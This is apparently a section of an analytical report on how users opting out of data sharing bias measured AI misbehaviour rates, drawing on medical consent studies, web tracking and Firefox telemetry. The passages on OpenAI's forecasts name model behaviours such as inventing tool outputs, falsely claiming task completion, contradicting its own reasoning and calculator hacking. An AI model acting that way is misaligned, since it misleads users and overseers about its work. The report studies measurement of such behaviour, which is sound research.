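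That makes k about 3.1. With p at 0.51, the death rate for all eligible patients would be about 14.2%, so a rate based on consenters alone would be roughly half the true rate. *Ethical issues in implementation research* adds that seeking consent used a quarter of the study's budget. Kho, Duffett and colleagues (2009) report in *Written informed consent and selection bias in observational studies using medical records* that the investigators thought the bias serious enough to stop their follow-up surveys and record linkage.

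However, death was both the outcome and a reason for not consenting, since a patient who dies within hours of reaching hospital may never be asked. The registry therefore shows how large consent bias can become when the outcome itself prevents people from consenting. It provides much weaker evidence about people who could choose and refused.

### Brain malformations in Scotland

In *Bias from requiring explicit consent from all participants in observational research*, Al-Shahi, Vousden and Warlow (2005) studied all 187 adults in Scotland diagnosed between 1999 and 2002 with a brain arteriovenous malformation, a tangle of abnormal blood vessels that can bleed or cause seizures. They asked for consent by post, through each patient's family doctor. An ethics committee also let them follow everyone who did not explicitly refuse, using medical records and questionnaires to doctors. This gave them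 an unusually good opportunity to study people who had not consented.

Of the 187 patients, 111 (59%) consented. None of the other 76 explicitly refused. Doctors had discouraged the researchers from approaching 56 of them, most often because the patient was anxious about the diagnosis, had died or was cognitively impaired. The other 20 did not reply.

After a year, 12% of consenters were dead or dependent on other people, compared with 38% of the rest, so k was about 3.3. Among survivors, 12% of consenters and 23% of the rest were dependent, so k was about 2. Deaths therefore explain much of the difference, but perhaps not all.

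Seizures, by contrast, were more common among consenters. During follow-up, 42 consenters (38%) had a first seizure, compared with 13 of the others (17%), so k was about 0.45. Patients who died early had less time to have a seizure, but consenters still had seizures sooner in an analysis that allowed for this. Relying on consenters would therefore have understated the rates of death and disability and overstated the rate of seizures. If the same is true of chatbot data, a developer that tracks 20 kinds of misbehaviour cannot assume that one value of k applies to all of them.

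The two groups of patients did not differ significantly in age, sex or the deprivation of their neighbourhood. Weighting the consenters to match the whole group on these characteristics would have changed the results very little, and an analyst might have taken the similarity as evidence that the sample was representative. A developer could make the same mistake if its consenting and opted-out users were similar in subscription plan, country and language.

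Al-Shahi and colleagues also found that a comparison between patients changed when they included only consenters. In the whole group, 8 of the 92 patients whose malformation had already bled when they were diagnosed bled again, while 2 of the other 95 had a bleed. Among consenters the figures were 2 of 52 and 1 of 59, and the difference was no longer statistically significant. The researchers attributed this to consent bias, but with only three bleeds left to analyse, the smaller sample could have removed the significance even if the consenters had been typical. The risk ratio also fell from about 4 to about 2, but three bleeds are too few to show whether that fall was real.

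### Differences without a consistent direction

Kho and colleagues reviewed 17 studies that asked patients for access to their medical records. About two thirds of the patients consented. Consenters and non-consenters differed in age, sex, health and other characteristics, but the direction and size of the differences varied from study to study.

*REPRESENT* (2023), a later and larger study, found a very different pattern from the one in the stroke registry. It covers more than 40,000 patients admitted to hospital in Switzerland in one year, 64% of whom did not consent to the use of their data. The consenters were sicker in many respects. They were older, had longer recent hospital stays and were more likely to have cancer or chronic heart disease, but they were less likely to have dementia or to misuse drugs. A researcher using only consenters' records would overestimate the share of the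 hospital's patients with cancer and underestimate the share with dementia.

Buckley, Murphy and colleagues (2007), in *Selection bias resulting from the requirement for prior consent in observational research*, came closer to studying people who made a choice. They sent questionnaires to 1,269 people with heart disease from 35 Irish general practices. Of the 876 who replied, 574 agreed to take part in further research and 302 did not. Consenters were more likely to have their blood pressure and cholesterol under control. The odds ratio for cholesterol was 1.71 after adjustment for other characteristics. If 60% of decliners had their cholesterol under control, for example, that ratio would imply that about 72% of consenters did. High cholesterol would then affect 40% of decliners and 28% of consenters, a k of about 1.4. The study measured risk factors, not deaths or heart attacks, so it doesn't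 show how much worse the decliners went on to fare.

An estimate based only on people who consent can be noticeably wrong even when most people consent. *Opt-In and Opt-Out Consent Procedures* (Wieland-Jorna and colleagues, 2023), a systematic review, includes a New Zealand breast cancer registry that obtained consent from about 90% of women with invasive cancer. Cancer had spread to other parts of the body in 3% of the women who consented and 13% of the rest. The rate for all the women was therefore about 4%, so the consenters' figure was about a quarter too low. The registry could not separate women who refused from women whose doctors never gave them the form.

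The table compares the results that allow a calculation of k.

| Group and outcome | Share who consented | Rate in consenters | Rate in the rest | k | Rate in everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian stroke patients, death in hospital | 51% | 6.9% | 21.7% | 3.1 | 14.2% |
| Scottish malformation patients, dead or dependent after a year | 59% | 12% | 38% | 3.3 | 22% |
| Scottish malformation patients, first seizure in follow-up | 59% | 38% | 17% | 0.45 | 29% |
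| New Zealand breast cancer patients, cancer that had spread | 90% | 3% | 13% | 4.3 | 4% |

These values are not typical. Researchers are more likely to write about consent when it has damaged their study, and all three groups with k above 3 involve serious illness.

### What the default changes

Most of the patients missing from these studies had never refused. An opt-in rule lets researchers use a person's data only if the person agrees, so anyone who doesn't respond is left out. An opt-out rule includes those people, because researchers may use the data unless the person objects. *Nudging Consent & the New Opt-Out System* (Meszaros, Ho and Corrales Compagnucci, 2024) attributes the effect of such defaults to people's tendency to stay with whatever option requires no decision.

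The choice between opt-in and opt-out matters more in some places than in others. *Ethical issues in implementation research* compares two studies of access to family doctors' records, one American and one British, in which 67% and 61% of patients consented. In the American study 25% refused and 8% did not reply, while in the British one 7% refused and 32% did not reply. An opt-out rule would have included the patients who did not reply, raising the share whose records could be used to 75% in the American study and 93% in the British one.

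The strongest evidence on defaults comes from an Australian trial by Berry and colleagues, described in a review by Wieland-Jorna and colleagues. Berry's team wanted to link children's vaccination records to hospital data, and randomly assigned 1,129 mothers to an opt-in or an opt-out request. The consent rate was 21% under opt-in and 96% under opt-out. Because assignment was random, the gap cannot be due to the kind of mothers in each group.

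Across the 13 studies in the review that used only an opt-in request, the average consent rate was 84%, which makes the default look much less important than it was in the Australian trial, but the rate varied with how people were asked. Requests by post obtained consent from 57% of people on average, spoken requests from 86%, and requests made during registration or intake from 90%. A developer that asks every new user to choose during sign-up may therefore get a very different p from one that leaves the choice in a settings menu, even if both call their system opt-in.

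In the Australian trial, mothers with a university education were about 3.4 times as likely to opt in as those who had left school by about 16, and mothers with the highest household incomes were about twice as likely as those with the lowest. Under opt-out, consenters and refusers did not differ significantly in education or income. This is weak evidence that they were alike, because only 25 mothers refused, too few to detect anything but large differences.

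An opt-out rule can reduce the bias even if refusers differ from consenters as much as they do under opt-in. Suppose refusers have three times the consenters' rate of some outcome under both rules (k = 3). With the trial's consent rates, the true overall rate would be about 2.6 times the consenters' rate under opt-in, but only 1.09 times under opt-out. The opt-out error would be as large as the opt-in error only if k under opt-out were about 37.

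However, k will probably not be the same under both rules. An opt-out rule includes people who would have ignored a request for consent and excludes only those who cared enough to object. A study at the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota suggests who might object. About 79% of patients actively agreed to research on their records and 3.2% refused. State law allowed the clinic to count silence as agreement, which raised the usable share to 96.8%. According to Al-Shahi and colleagues, women, people who lived near the clinic and people with sensitive diagnoses such as mood disorders were less willing to give permission. The clinic could therefore undercount mood disorders under the opt-out rule even if it measured most other things well.

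Junghans, Feder and colleagues (2005), in *Recruiting patients to medical research*, compared opt-in and opt-out recruitment for a study that asked for more than access to records. They randomly assigned 510 patients with angina, chest pain caused by poor blood flow to the heart, to one of the two methods. Patients in the opt-in group had to reply if they wanted to take part, while the researchers telephoned patients in the opt-out group unless they had declined. In the opt-in group, 38% of patients came to the clinic, compared with 50% in the opt-out group.

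The opt-in recruits were healthier than the opt-out recruits. 9% of them had marked limits on their physical activity, compared with 20% of the opt-out recruits, and 69% were being treated for angina, compared with 82%. Junghans and colleagues think the extra effort of opting in may have put off sicker patients. They had no health data on the people who never came, so they could not measure how much either sample differed from the full group of patients.

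In principle, the trial can also show what the additional recruits were like, using the same reasoning as the randomised consent request described earlier. If the opt-out method only added people to those who would have opted in, about 56% of the additional recruits had marked limits on their activity. But the same calculation for angina treatment gives 125%, which is impossible. Chance could explain this in a trial of 510 people, or the telephone calls may have attracted some patients and put off others. A developer that randomised its consent request could also get an impossible estimate.

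### Opting out of health research in England

England's national data opt-out, introduced in 2018, operates on a scale closer to a chatbot's. It lets patients stop the National Health Service (NHS) from using their confidential records for most research and planning. Tazare, Henderson and colleagues (2024), in *NHS national data opt-outs*, tracked opt-outs through 2021, when a plan to create a central database of family doctors' records led to a public campaign against it. In June alone about 1.3 million people opted out, and the rate rose from 2.77% to 4.97% of registered patients.

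The rate has risen slowly since then, reaching 5.62% at the end of May 2026 (Understanding Patient Data, *About the UK Patient Data Sentiment Tracker*, 2026). The minister responsible for health innovation told Parliament in a letter that there had been about 60,000 more opt-outs in four months (Stanciuc, *Health minister says mistrust of Palantir is pushing NHS patients to opt out*, 2026). The minister linked the increase to media interest and was concerned about public mistrust of Palantir, the American company whose software the NHS uses for its data platform. The minister also wrote that the rate was below 1% before the 2021 campaign, which conflicts with the NHS figures that Tazare and colleagues analysed.

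The 2021 campaign changed which people opted out, as well as how many. In May 2021, people in their seventies had the highest opt-out rate of any age group, at 4.0%. By the end of June, the highest rate was 6.4%, among people in their thirties. At that point, local rates ranged from 2.3% in Doncaster to 11.4% in Oldham, with no clear link to deprivation. A study comparing health before and after that June could mistake the loss of younger adults from its data for a change in the population's health.

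Sources disagree about whether these opt-outs have harmed research. *National data opt out programme* (2020), a paper on maternity statistics, argues that they make health data less reliable. The campaign group medConfidential argues in *GPDOO numbers* (2026) that the best evidence shows "no material effect" and that researchers would have publicised any damage they found. The size of the possible error gives medConfidential some support. With 5.62% of patients missing, the true rate would be only 11% higher than the measured one even if k were 3. But researchers' silence is poor evidence, because they cannot see the outcomes of people who have opted out. Tazare and colleagues conclude for this reason that the effect on research cannot be quantified.

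Some English patients may also be missing from the data because someone else opted them out. medConfidential found that fewer than ten practices account for 10% of opt-outs under a separate scheme that stops records from leaving the family doctor. It suggests that some of these practices may have treated opting patients out as the safe default. Those patients would be in much the same position as office workers who are opted out through their employer's chatbot account.

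Many other people believe they have opted out when they have not. In Understanding Patient Data's survey of 1,279 British adults in May 2026, 27% thought they had opted out. If all of them had, and k were 3, the true rate would be 54% higher than the measured one, rather than 11% higher. England's high p therefore depends partly on people not knowing their settings, and a campaign to inform them could lower it.

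The survey also found that people who thought they had opted out were more confident than average that the NHS keeps their data safe. If the English opt-out rate applies to these respondents, at most about a fifth of them had really opted out, so their answers are weak evidence about whether the people missing from the data are especially distrustful.

### Surveys in which consent mattered little

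Sakshaug and Kreuter (2012) found much less consent bias in a German panel survey about employment and welfare benefits. Interviewers asked respondents whether researchers could link their answers to official employment records. Those records existed for the whole sample, including people who said no, so Sakshaug and Kreuter could compare consenters with refusers directly. Refusals to link biased only a few estimates, and the bias was generally small compared with the errors caused by people who declined the survey or gave wrong answers.

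This is a good reason not to treat the stroke registry as typical. The people in the German survey were well enough to answer questions, and receiving benefits does not prevent someone from consenting the way a severe stroke does. But everyone asked about linkage had already agreed to an interview. The least cooperative people had dropped out earlier, and Sakshaug and Kreuter counted their absence as a different kind of error. A chatbot has no such earlier stage, so its privacy setting might exclude both the people who would refuse an interview and those who would refuse only linkage.

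Consent bias could also be smaller than other errors in a misbehaviour rate. In the earlier example of a misjudged false-positive rate, the developer estimated 57 per 100,000 when the true rate was 35. If the developer observes 80% of its traffic, k would have to be about 4 for missing users to cause an error that large. A developer with an untested grader might therefore do better to check the grader before spending money on persuading more users to consent.

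### How far the medical results apply to chatbots

The medical studies show that consent bias can be large, but their values of k are a poor guide to its size in chatbot data. Several of the largest values came from patients who had died or were too ill to consent. A chatbot's misbehaviour does not normally prevent the user from sharing data, although some users may delete a conversation because of it.

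The outcomes also differ, because a stroke patient's death depends heavily on the patient's own condition, while a false claim to have searched the web depends on both the model and the request. The Mayo Clinic's patients with mood disorders are probably a better parallel than the stroke patients, because a sensitive subject may have given them a reason to refuse. If so, consent bias should be largest for behaviours tied to sensitive subjects, such as encouraging emotional dependence.

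Uncertainty about the direction of the bias applies more easily to AI models, since it does not depend on anyone being ill. In the Scottish and Swiss studies, people who had not consented had some outcomes more often than consenters and others less often. A developer therefore has no good medical precedent for assuming that its published misbehavior rates are all too low or all too high.

Defaults probably affect chatbot users too, if they leave settings alone as readily as patients ignore letters. OpenAI's consumer accounts share data unless the user objects, so p could be high among them, except in temporary chats. Its business accounts share data only if the organisation agrees, which is closer to the opt-in arrangement under which only 21% of the Australian mothers took part. The medical rates are shares of people, so a developer would have to convert them into shares of responses before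 using them as p.

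## What software and AI data show about users who opt out

Hospitals often have records of patients who decline to take part in research, but software companies usually have much less information about users who opt out. No AI developer appears to have published a misbehaviour rate for these users, so the available evidence is indirect. It comes from OpenAI's forecasts of misbehaviour, websites that could no longer observe some visitors after a change in European law, and a browser maker that could compare volunteers with almost everyone else.

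### How well OpenAI forecast misbehaviour

Williams and colleagues measured misbehaviour in ChatGPT mainly to test whether they could predict it before releasing a model. In their method, deployment simulation, they take a real conversation with an existing model, cut it off after one of the user's messages and have the new model write the next response. A grader flags misbehaviour in the new responses, and the share it flags is the forecast. After release, the researchers apply the same grader to the new model's real conversations and compare the two rates.

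They used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, about 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 with each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. For GPT-5.4, they finalized forecasts for all 20 categories before looking at the measured rates, although they had improved the method after the model's release. The table gives five of the results as rates per 100,000 responses.

| Behaviour | Measured in GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Measured in GPT-5.4 |
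|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing a tool's output | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Falsely claiming to have completed a task | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Stating facts that its own reasoning contradicts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Across 60 forecasts for three models, forecast and measured rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. When the rate of a type of disallowed content changed at least 1.5-fold between one model and the next, the forecasts predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's usual test, which uses prompts that have caused misbehaviour before, did so in 7.

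Deployment simulation had a harder time beating the simple assumption that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as GPT-5.2. It came closer to the actual rate in only 11 of the 20 categories, and it was no better overall on the measure the researchers had chosen in advance. It did better in categories where the rate had changed at least 1.5-fold, coming closer in 8 of 11.

The largest error was for calculator hacking, which was 21 times as common as forecast. To find the cause of such errors, the researchers had GPT-5.4 answer prompts from its own deployment again in the test environment. The rates of misbehaviour would have been about the same if that environment had matched ChatGPT, but they differed widely for the worst-forecast behaviours. The researchers therefore mainly blame the environment rather than the choice of conversations. They suspect they generated the test responses with different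 software from ChatGPT's, and have since fixed this.

Better engineering can probably reduce such errors further. In a separate test, the researchers used about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees worked with Codex, and had another model imitate the tools that Codex calls. A third model then tried to tell real sessions from simulated ones. It picked the simulated one as real 49.5% of the time, about as often as if it had guessed.

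### Why accurate forecasts are no evidence about opted-out users

The ChatGPT forecasts and the rates used to check them both come from consenting users, so their agreement cannot show whether there is consent bias. Williams and colleagues do not draw this conclusion, but it follows from their study's design.

Let F be the forecast and O the measured rate. The accuracy of the forecast depends on F/O, while the rate for the whole deployment is

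overall rate = O × (p + (1 − p)k)

Only the second expression includes the relative rate k. For misstated or invented tool outputs, the forecast of 198.2 was within 5% of the measured 206.8. If p is 0.8, the overall rate is about 186 when k is 0.5, 207 when k is 1 and 290 when k is 3, but the forecast looks equally accurate in all three cases.

The error on calculator hacking is no more informative about opted-out users, because 1.7 and 35.2 are both rates for consenting users. OpenAI could eliminate that error and still not know how often opted-out users encounter the behaviour.

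Comparing the forecast with the later measurement could reveal a change in who consents. Williams and colleagues mention that privacy updates can alter which conversations are available for forecasting. If many users opted out between the forecast and the measurement, the two samples would cover different people and the forecast might fail. But a group missing from both samples would not affect the comparison.

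Deployment simulation could measure part of k if OpenAI got permission to use some opted-out users' conversations, for example through the follow-up sample described earlier. The same model would answer prompts from both groups in the same environment, so any difference in its misbehaviour rate beyond chance and grader error would come from the prompts. A model might also behave differently if told that a conversation would be used for training, and this test would miss that unless the simulation reproduced what the model is told.

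### Forecasts from volunteered chats

WildChat, a public dataset of volunteered chats, provides a rough test of how much the choice of conversations matters. Its users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for sharing their chats. Williams and colleagues had newer models answer prompts from 100,000 of these conversations and compared how often the models misbehaved with the rates measured in ChatGPT. On average, the WildChat forecasts were wrong by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent ChatGPT traffic. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more often in 63.9% of cases.

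Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the test to five models and 19 categories. They found that 95% of the WildChat forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the measured rate. In the six categories most relevant to agents, meaning models that use tools and carry out tasks in several steps, errors were about 37 times as large as in the others. These six include inventing tool results and falsely claiming to have completed a task.

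Sheahan and Carroll also report an average error of 3.6-fold across all eight of their misalignment categories, which include these six. This figure and the previous one can both be right only if the errors were averaged differently, and a few extreme errors probably account for much of the larger figure.

It would be easy to read the WildChat results as a measurement of consent bias, since its users volunteered and its forecasts were worse. But WildChat differs from recent ChatGPT traffic in several other ways:

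- The chats date from April 2023 to May 2024, two to three years before the traffic they were used to predict. Even for a single model in ChatGPT, Williams and colleagues found that weekly misbehaviour rates varied considerably, though changes to the model's instructions may explain some of this.
- Users reached the models through a site hosted by Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, and not through ChatGPT itself.
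- About two thirds of the sampled conversations contained no more than two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. They had little of the tool use in which agent-related misbehaviour occurs.

The comparison also includes no users known to have refused to share their data. The ChatGPT users had left data sharing on or chosen it, and the WildChat users had agreed to publication. The comparison can show that two groups of consenting users produce different forecasts, but not how either group differs from people who refused. A better test would collect volunteered chats from ChatGPT in the same weeks as the ordinary sample. This would remove the differences in date and service, but it would still compare only users who were more willing to share with users who were less willing.

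Despite these differences, the average WildChat error was only about 1.4 times the error from recent traffic. For ordinary chat behaviours, this makes it somewhat less likely that a different mix of requests alone would give opted-out users a k of 3 or more. A large k is more plausible for agent-related behaviours, especially because many business users are opted out by default and probably do more agent work.

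### Visitors who refused tracking

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, required websites to obtain consent before processing much of their visitors' data. *Regulating Privacy Online* (Goldberg, Johnson and Shriver, 2024) studied 1,084 companies that measured their website traffic with Adobe's software. After the law took effect, the page views and revenue that the software recorded from EU users fell by about 12%.

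A fall like this can mean that websites recorded fewer of their visitors or that fewer people came. *Balancing act* (2023), a policy brief by Goldberg from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), explains how the researchers separated the two. The visits still recorded involved more page views and more revenue than before, which suggested that consenting visitors were more valuable than those no longer recorded. Using this difference in a model, the researchers estimated that between 0.6% and 11.7% of users had refused consent, and that real revenue had fallen by at least 0.4%. The width of the first range suggests that an AI developer's observed share p would be hard to infer from outside.

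Aridor, Che and Salz (2022), in *The Effect of Privacy Regulation on the Data Industry*, found a similar change in who remained. They used data from a company that places advertisements on travel websites and tracks visitors with cookies, small files that identify a browser. The number of cookies the company observed fell by about 12.5%, and the remaining ones were 8% more likely to reappear over time. If that increase came entirely from the loss of visitors who opted out, the lost cookies were about 40% as likely to reappear as those that stayed (k of about 0.4).

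This has two explanations, with different implications for chatbots. One is that infrequent visitors trusted the site less and refused consent. If chatbot users behave the same way, observed traffic contains too many habitual users. The other is that the people who opted out had already been deleting cookies or browsing privately. Each of their visits had created a new cookie that never reappeared, so one person could look like many. Aridor and colleagues think their advertising data fits this explanation better. In that case, the 12.5% fall in cookies would overstate the share of people who opted out, and the low k would partly result from overcounting them.

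The advertising company also predicted which visitors would buy something, and its predictions did not become significantly worse after the law took effect. But the company could no longer observe people who had opted out, so it could check its predictions only on those who remained. OpenAI's forecasts have the same limitation. The results for shoppers are also of little help in estimating k for misbehaviour, since whether someone returns to a travel site has no obvious connection with whether a chatbot invents a fact.

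### Firefox volunteers and everyone else

In 2011, Mozilla asked people using test versions of its Firefox browser to share detailed performance data, and fewer than 3% agreed. A separate system recorded how long Firefox took to start and collected this from nearly every installation, because few people had turned it off. Mozilla's *Comparing the Bias in Telemetry Data vs The Typical Firefox User* (2011) found no significant difference in start-up times between the volunteers and the wider group in November of that year, and concluded that the volunteers were representative on that measure.

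This is the most direct evidence from software that a small group of volunteers can resemble everyone else, but it is weaker than it looks. The main test averaged results from 1,000 samples of about 20,000 records each. On average, the volunteers' browsers started about 2% faster, with a 95% interval from roughly 10% faster to 6% slower. Mozilla had 1.9 billion records, enough to look for much smaller differences. A second test used them all, but it grouped start-up times into bins, which the analyst acknowledged made differences harder to detect.

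Mozilla's *Determine how representative telemetry pings are of general population*, the project's working record, includes an earlier analysis for September 2011 that was less reassuring. Among people using Firefox 7, volunteers' start-up times were about 30% shorter than everyone's. In versions 8 and 9 the two groups were similar "except at extremes". Version 8 was still in testing, so the analyst may have been comparing volunteers with other people who liked to try unfinished software. The differences at the extremes matter for AI because a developer measuring misbehaviour is counting rare events rather than describing a typical response.

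Start-up time depends mostly on a person's computer and add-ons, which have little to do with attitudes to privacy. It is much easier to measure from volunteers' data than the use of private browsing, which Chen and colleagues expected such data to understate. The closest chatbot equivalent of start-up time might be a model's response time.

Mozilla later became more sceptical of volunteers. An older version of *Analysis Gotchas*, a guide for Mozilla's data analysts, called people who had switched on detailed sharing in the settings menu "useless for analysis" because of selection bias. It recommended asking people to install a test version, which shares this data automatically. According to the current version of the guide, Mozilla collects a limited set of data from every installation that has not turned telemetry off, and most other measurements only from people who install test versions.

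An AI developer could make a comparison like the 2011 one by recording, if its privacy terms allowed, something less sensitive than misbehaviour for all users, such as the number of tool calls in each response. A large difference between consenting and opted-out users would give reason to distrust the published rate of invented tool results. Similar numbers would be weaker evidence in favour of that rate, because users can use the same tools for very different purposes.

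The guide also gives a real example of how the unit of measurement changes a result. In one test version of Firefox, the browser was the default in about 46% of installations, but those installations sent 63% of the reports Mozilla received because they reported more often.

### Who sets the opt-out

Firefox also shows how strongly a default affects p. According to Mozilla's *Program Management/Programs/Telemetry/Improve Opt-in*, only about 2% of users shared performance data when they had to opt in. Mozilla planned to turn on sharing by default in its two earliest test versions, Nightly and Aurora. In a later Mozilla discussion, an analyst found sharing enabled in 88% of Nightly installations but only 6% of installations of Beta, a more finished test version. Nightly users are more technical and may be keener to help, but that probably doesn't explain most of such a large gap.

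Sometimes someone other than the user or the developer decides whether software sends telemetry. Mozilla's *Data Collection* explains that an organisation can switch it off through its own policies. Hommey (2016) asked on a Mozilla mailing list whether copies of Firefox packaged by Linux distributions sent telemetry. The answer mattered because Mozilla was about to use such data to decide which audio systems to support.

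Lawenda (2026), in *Who sets the consent signal?*, measured how often websites' opt-outs from AI training come from the default settings of the companies that build or host them. Websites can opt out by adding a line to robots.txt, a file listing what automated programs may collect. Lawenda examined the files of about 3.4 million websites in Poland, the Czech Republic, Slovakia, Hungary and Germany in October 2026 and compared them with these companies' templates. The share of sites that had opted out ranged from 0.70% in Germany to 3.82% in the Czech Republic. Default settings accounted for between 15% and 78% of opt-outs, depending on the country.

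Most of the Czech opt-outs came from one company, the online shop platform Shoptet, which appears to have added the opt-out to its shops in a single update in August or September 2026. Without that update, only 0.84% of Czech sites would have opted out, assuming that none of the shops would have done so themselves. The update therefore probably more than quadrupled the Czech opt-out rate within weeks. Across the platforms Lawenda studied, opt-outs that were on by default covered 60% to 95% of a platform's sites, while those that owners had to switch on covered at most 2.1%.

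Shop owners deciding whether AI companies may use their web pages face a different choice from people deciding whether to share private conversations. The result applies to chatbot users only if they are also slow to change a default. The Firefox figures and the Australian trial of opt-in and opt-out consent support that assumption.

When users are opted out by default, their status reflects their product or employer much more than their attitude to privacy. Weighting by product can then correct for some of the missing traffic, though users who changed a setting to share their data may be unusual. Weighting cannot correct for missing Enterprise and API traffic, which OpenAI opts out by default and excludes entirely from its sample.

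Lawenda also found that opt-outs can distort estimates of how common opting out is. Researchers often take their lists of websites from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many AI developers use for training. Its crawler does not collect pages from sites that block it, so those sites rarely appear in the lists. In a random sample of registered Slovak domains, 2.94% of working sites on the Common Crawl list had opted out, compared with 4.78% of those missing from it. The list missed about a third of the country's opt-outs. Anyone who estimated chatbot opt-outs by surveying people who had donated their chats could make the same kind of mistake. The developer can avoid it because it holds the account settings.

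### What is known about opting out of AI training

No major AI developer appears to have published what share of its users or responses is opted out, or who the opted-out users are. Default settings give only a rough indication. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025), an analysis of developers' privacy policies, found that OpenAI and Microsoft offered ways to opt out of training, while Google and Meta described no clear route. Until September 2025, Anthropic used consumer chats for training only if users opted in. It then switched to using them unless users opted out. After that change, a misbehaviour rate for Claude based on consenting users would probably have covered a much larger group.

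*Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (2025) cites earlier research suggesting that many users may be unaware that companies can train on their chats or that some chatbots let them refuse. If so, the consenting group includes people who would object if they knew, and the opted-out group is smaller and more privacy-minded than it would be if everyone knew.

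The closest recent figure comes from *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement* (2026), a study of people who use chatbots for emotional support. Of the participants asked about the training opt-out, 14% said they had used it in earlier emotional conversations. If 14% of all responses were opted out and k were 3, the overall misbehaviour rate would be 28% higher than the published rate. But 14% is a poor estimate for chatbot users in general, because it is self-reported, comes from people discussing personal matters, and measures the share of people, not of responses.

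Deleting conversations was much more common. Of the participants asked about deletion, 46% had deleted emotionally sensitive conversations. If deleted conversations are also missing from a developer's sample, deletion could cause a larger error than the training opt-out does in the measured rate at which the model encourages emotional dependence.

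## Comparing two models when some users opt out

A developer deciding whether to release a new model may care less about its exact misbehaviour rate than about whether it misbehaves more than the model it replaces. Consent bias might cancel out of the comparison if it distorts both rates equally, but this happens only under fairly narrow conditions. Unlike measuring a single rate, comparing two models also lets the developer assign users to them at random, so that intention-to-treat analysis applies in its strict sense.

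### When the bias cancels

Suppose the developer observes 80% of responses (p = 0.8), and that opted-out users encounter some behaviour three times as often as consenting users under both models (k = 3). The overall rate is then 1.4 times the observed rate for each model. In incidents per 100,000 responses:

| | Model A | Model B | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed rate | 35 | 70 | 2 | 35 |
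| Overall rate | 49 | 98 | 2 | 49 |

The observed ratio is correct, but the observed difference is too small. In a billion responses, model B would produce 490,000 more incidents than model A, while the observed difference implies only 350,000 more. *Guidelines for estimating causal effects in pragmatic randomized trials* (Murray, Swanson and colleagues, 2019) advises medical researchers to report differences as well as ratios, because tripling a risk of 10% harms many more people than tripling a risk of 1%. A developer weighing the harm from a new model needs the difference for the same reason.

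The ratio is correct only if k is the same for both models. Otherwise

overall ratio = observed ratio × (p + (1 − p)k for B) / (p + (1 − p)k for A)

If model B's observed rate is twice model A's, it takes a fairly large difference in k to reverse the ranking. With a k of 1 for B, k for A would have to be above 6 before A became the worse model. But if the observed rates were 35 for A and 42 for B, a k above 2 for A would be enough.

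The models could easily have different values of k if one behaves better than the other on some tasks and worse on others. Suppose 20% of traffic is opted out, and long work tasks make up 10% of consenting traffic and 40% of opted-out traffic. Model A misbehaves 20 times per 100,000 responses in ordinary chats and 170 times in long tasks, while model B's rates are 10 and 260. Both models have an observed rate of 35, but across the whole deployment A's rate is 44 and B's is 50.

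### A screening trial in which many women refused

In 1963 the Health Insurance Plan of Greater New York (HIP) began a trial of breast cancer screening that shows how intention-to-treat analysis deals with refusal. Researchers randomly divided about 60,000 women aged 40 to 64 into two groups. They invited one group to have a breast examination and mammogram, then three more at yearly intervals. The other group continued with its usual medical care. About a third of the invited women refused.

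The HIP trial's researchers tracked deaths even among women who refused screening. According to the National Cancer Institute's *Learn About the HIP Breast Cancer Screening Trial*, they used the insurer's records, hospital claims, the New York cancer registry and death records.

*On the efficacy of screening for breast cancer* (Freedman, Petitti and Robins, 2004) gives the deaths in the first five years. Its group sizes are rounded and slightly larger than the National Cancer Institute's.

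| Group | Women | Breast cancer deaths | Per 1,000 women | Other deaths | Per 1,000 women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invited and screened | 20,200 | 23 | 1.1 | 428 | 21 |
| Invited but refused | 10,800 | 16 | 1.5 | 409 | 38 |
| All invited women | 31,000 | 39 | 1.3 | 837 | 27 |
| Controls | 31,000 | 63 | 2.0 | 879 | 28 |

An intention-to-treat analysis compares all the invited women with the controls. The invited women had 38% fewer breast cancer deaths, with a 95% interval of about 8% to 58%.

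Counting only the women who accepted screening would be misleading. A mammogram cannot prevent a heart attack, yet these women were less likely to die of something other than breast cancer, by 25% compared with the controls and by 44% compared with the women who refused. They must have been healthier to begin with. Including the women who refused gives the group offered screening almost the same rate of other deaths as the controls, as expected.

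The women who refused screening in the HIP trial in New York were more likely to die of other causes, but Threlfall and Woodman (2001), in *Risk of breast cancer in women who attend the NHS breast screening programme*, note that they developed breast cancer less often than the controls. The paper reports a similar pattern in north-west England, where 7,233 women who never attended screening had 121 breast cancers, compared with about 147 expected from earlier local rates. A trial in Edinburgh found no such difference. Because the New York refusers were less likely to get breast cancer, comparing screened women with them would make screening look less effective than it was, with only 23% fewer breast cancer deaths among the screened women.

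The trial also allows an estimate of what screening did for the women who accepted it, but only because it has death records for the women who refused. Because assignment was random, about 10,800 of the controls would presumably have refused an invitation too. If an invitation has no effect on women who refuse it, those controls would have had about 16 breast cancer deaths. That leaves 47 deaths among the 20,200 controls who would have accepted, compared with 23 among the women who were screened. Screening therefore roughly halved breast cancer deaths among women willing to have it, although the small numbers make the estimate imprecise.

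### Assigning users to models

An AI developer could run a similar trial by randomly assigning each user to model A or model B and recording the assignment. It would then grade a random sample of all the responses each group received, regardless of users' settings or whether they switched models. Finally, it would compare the two groups, keeping each user in the group they were assigned to. OpenAI's published rates for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 do not come from such a trial, so differences between them could partly reflect changes in who was using ChatGPT and for what.

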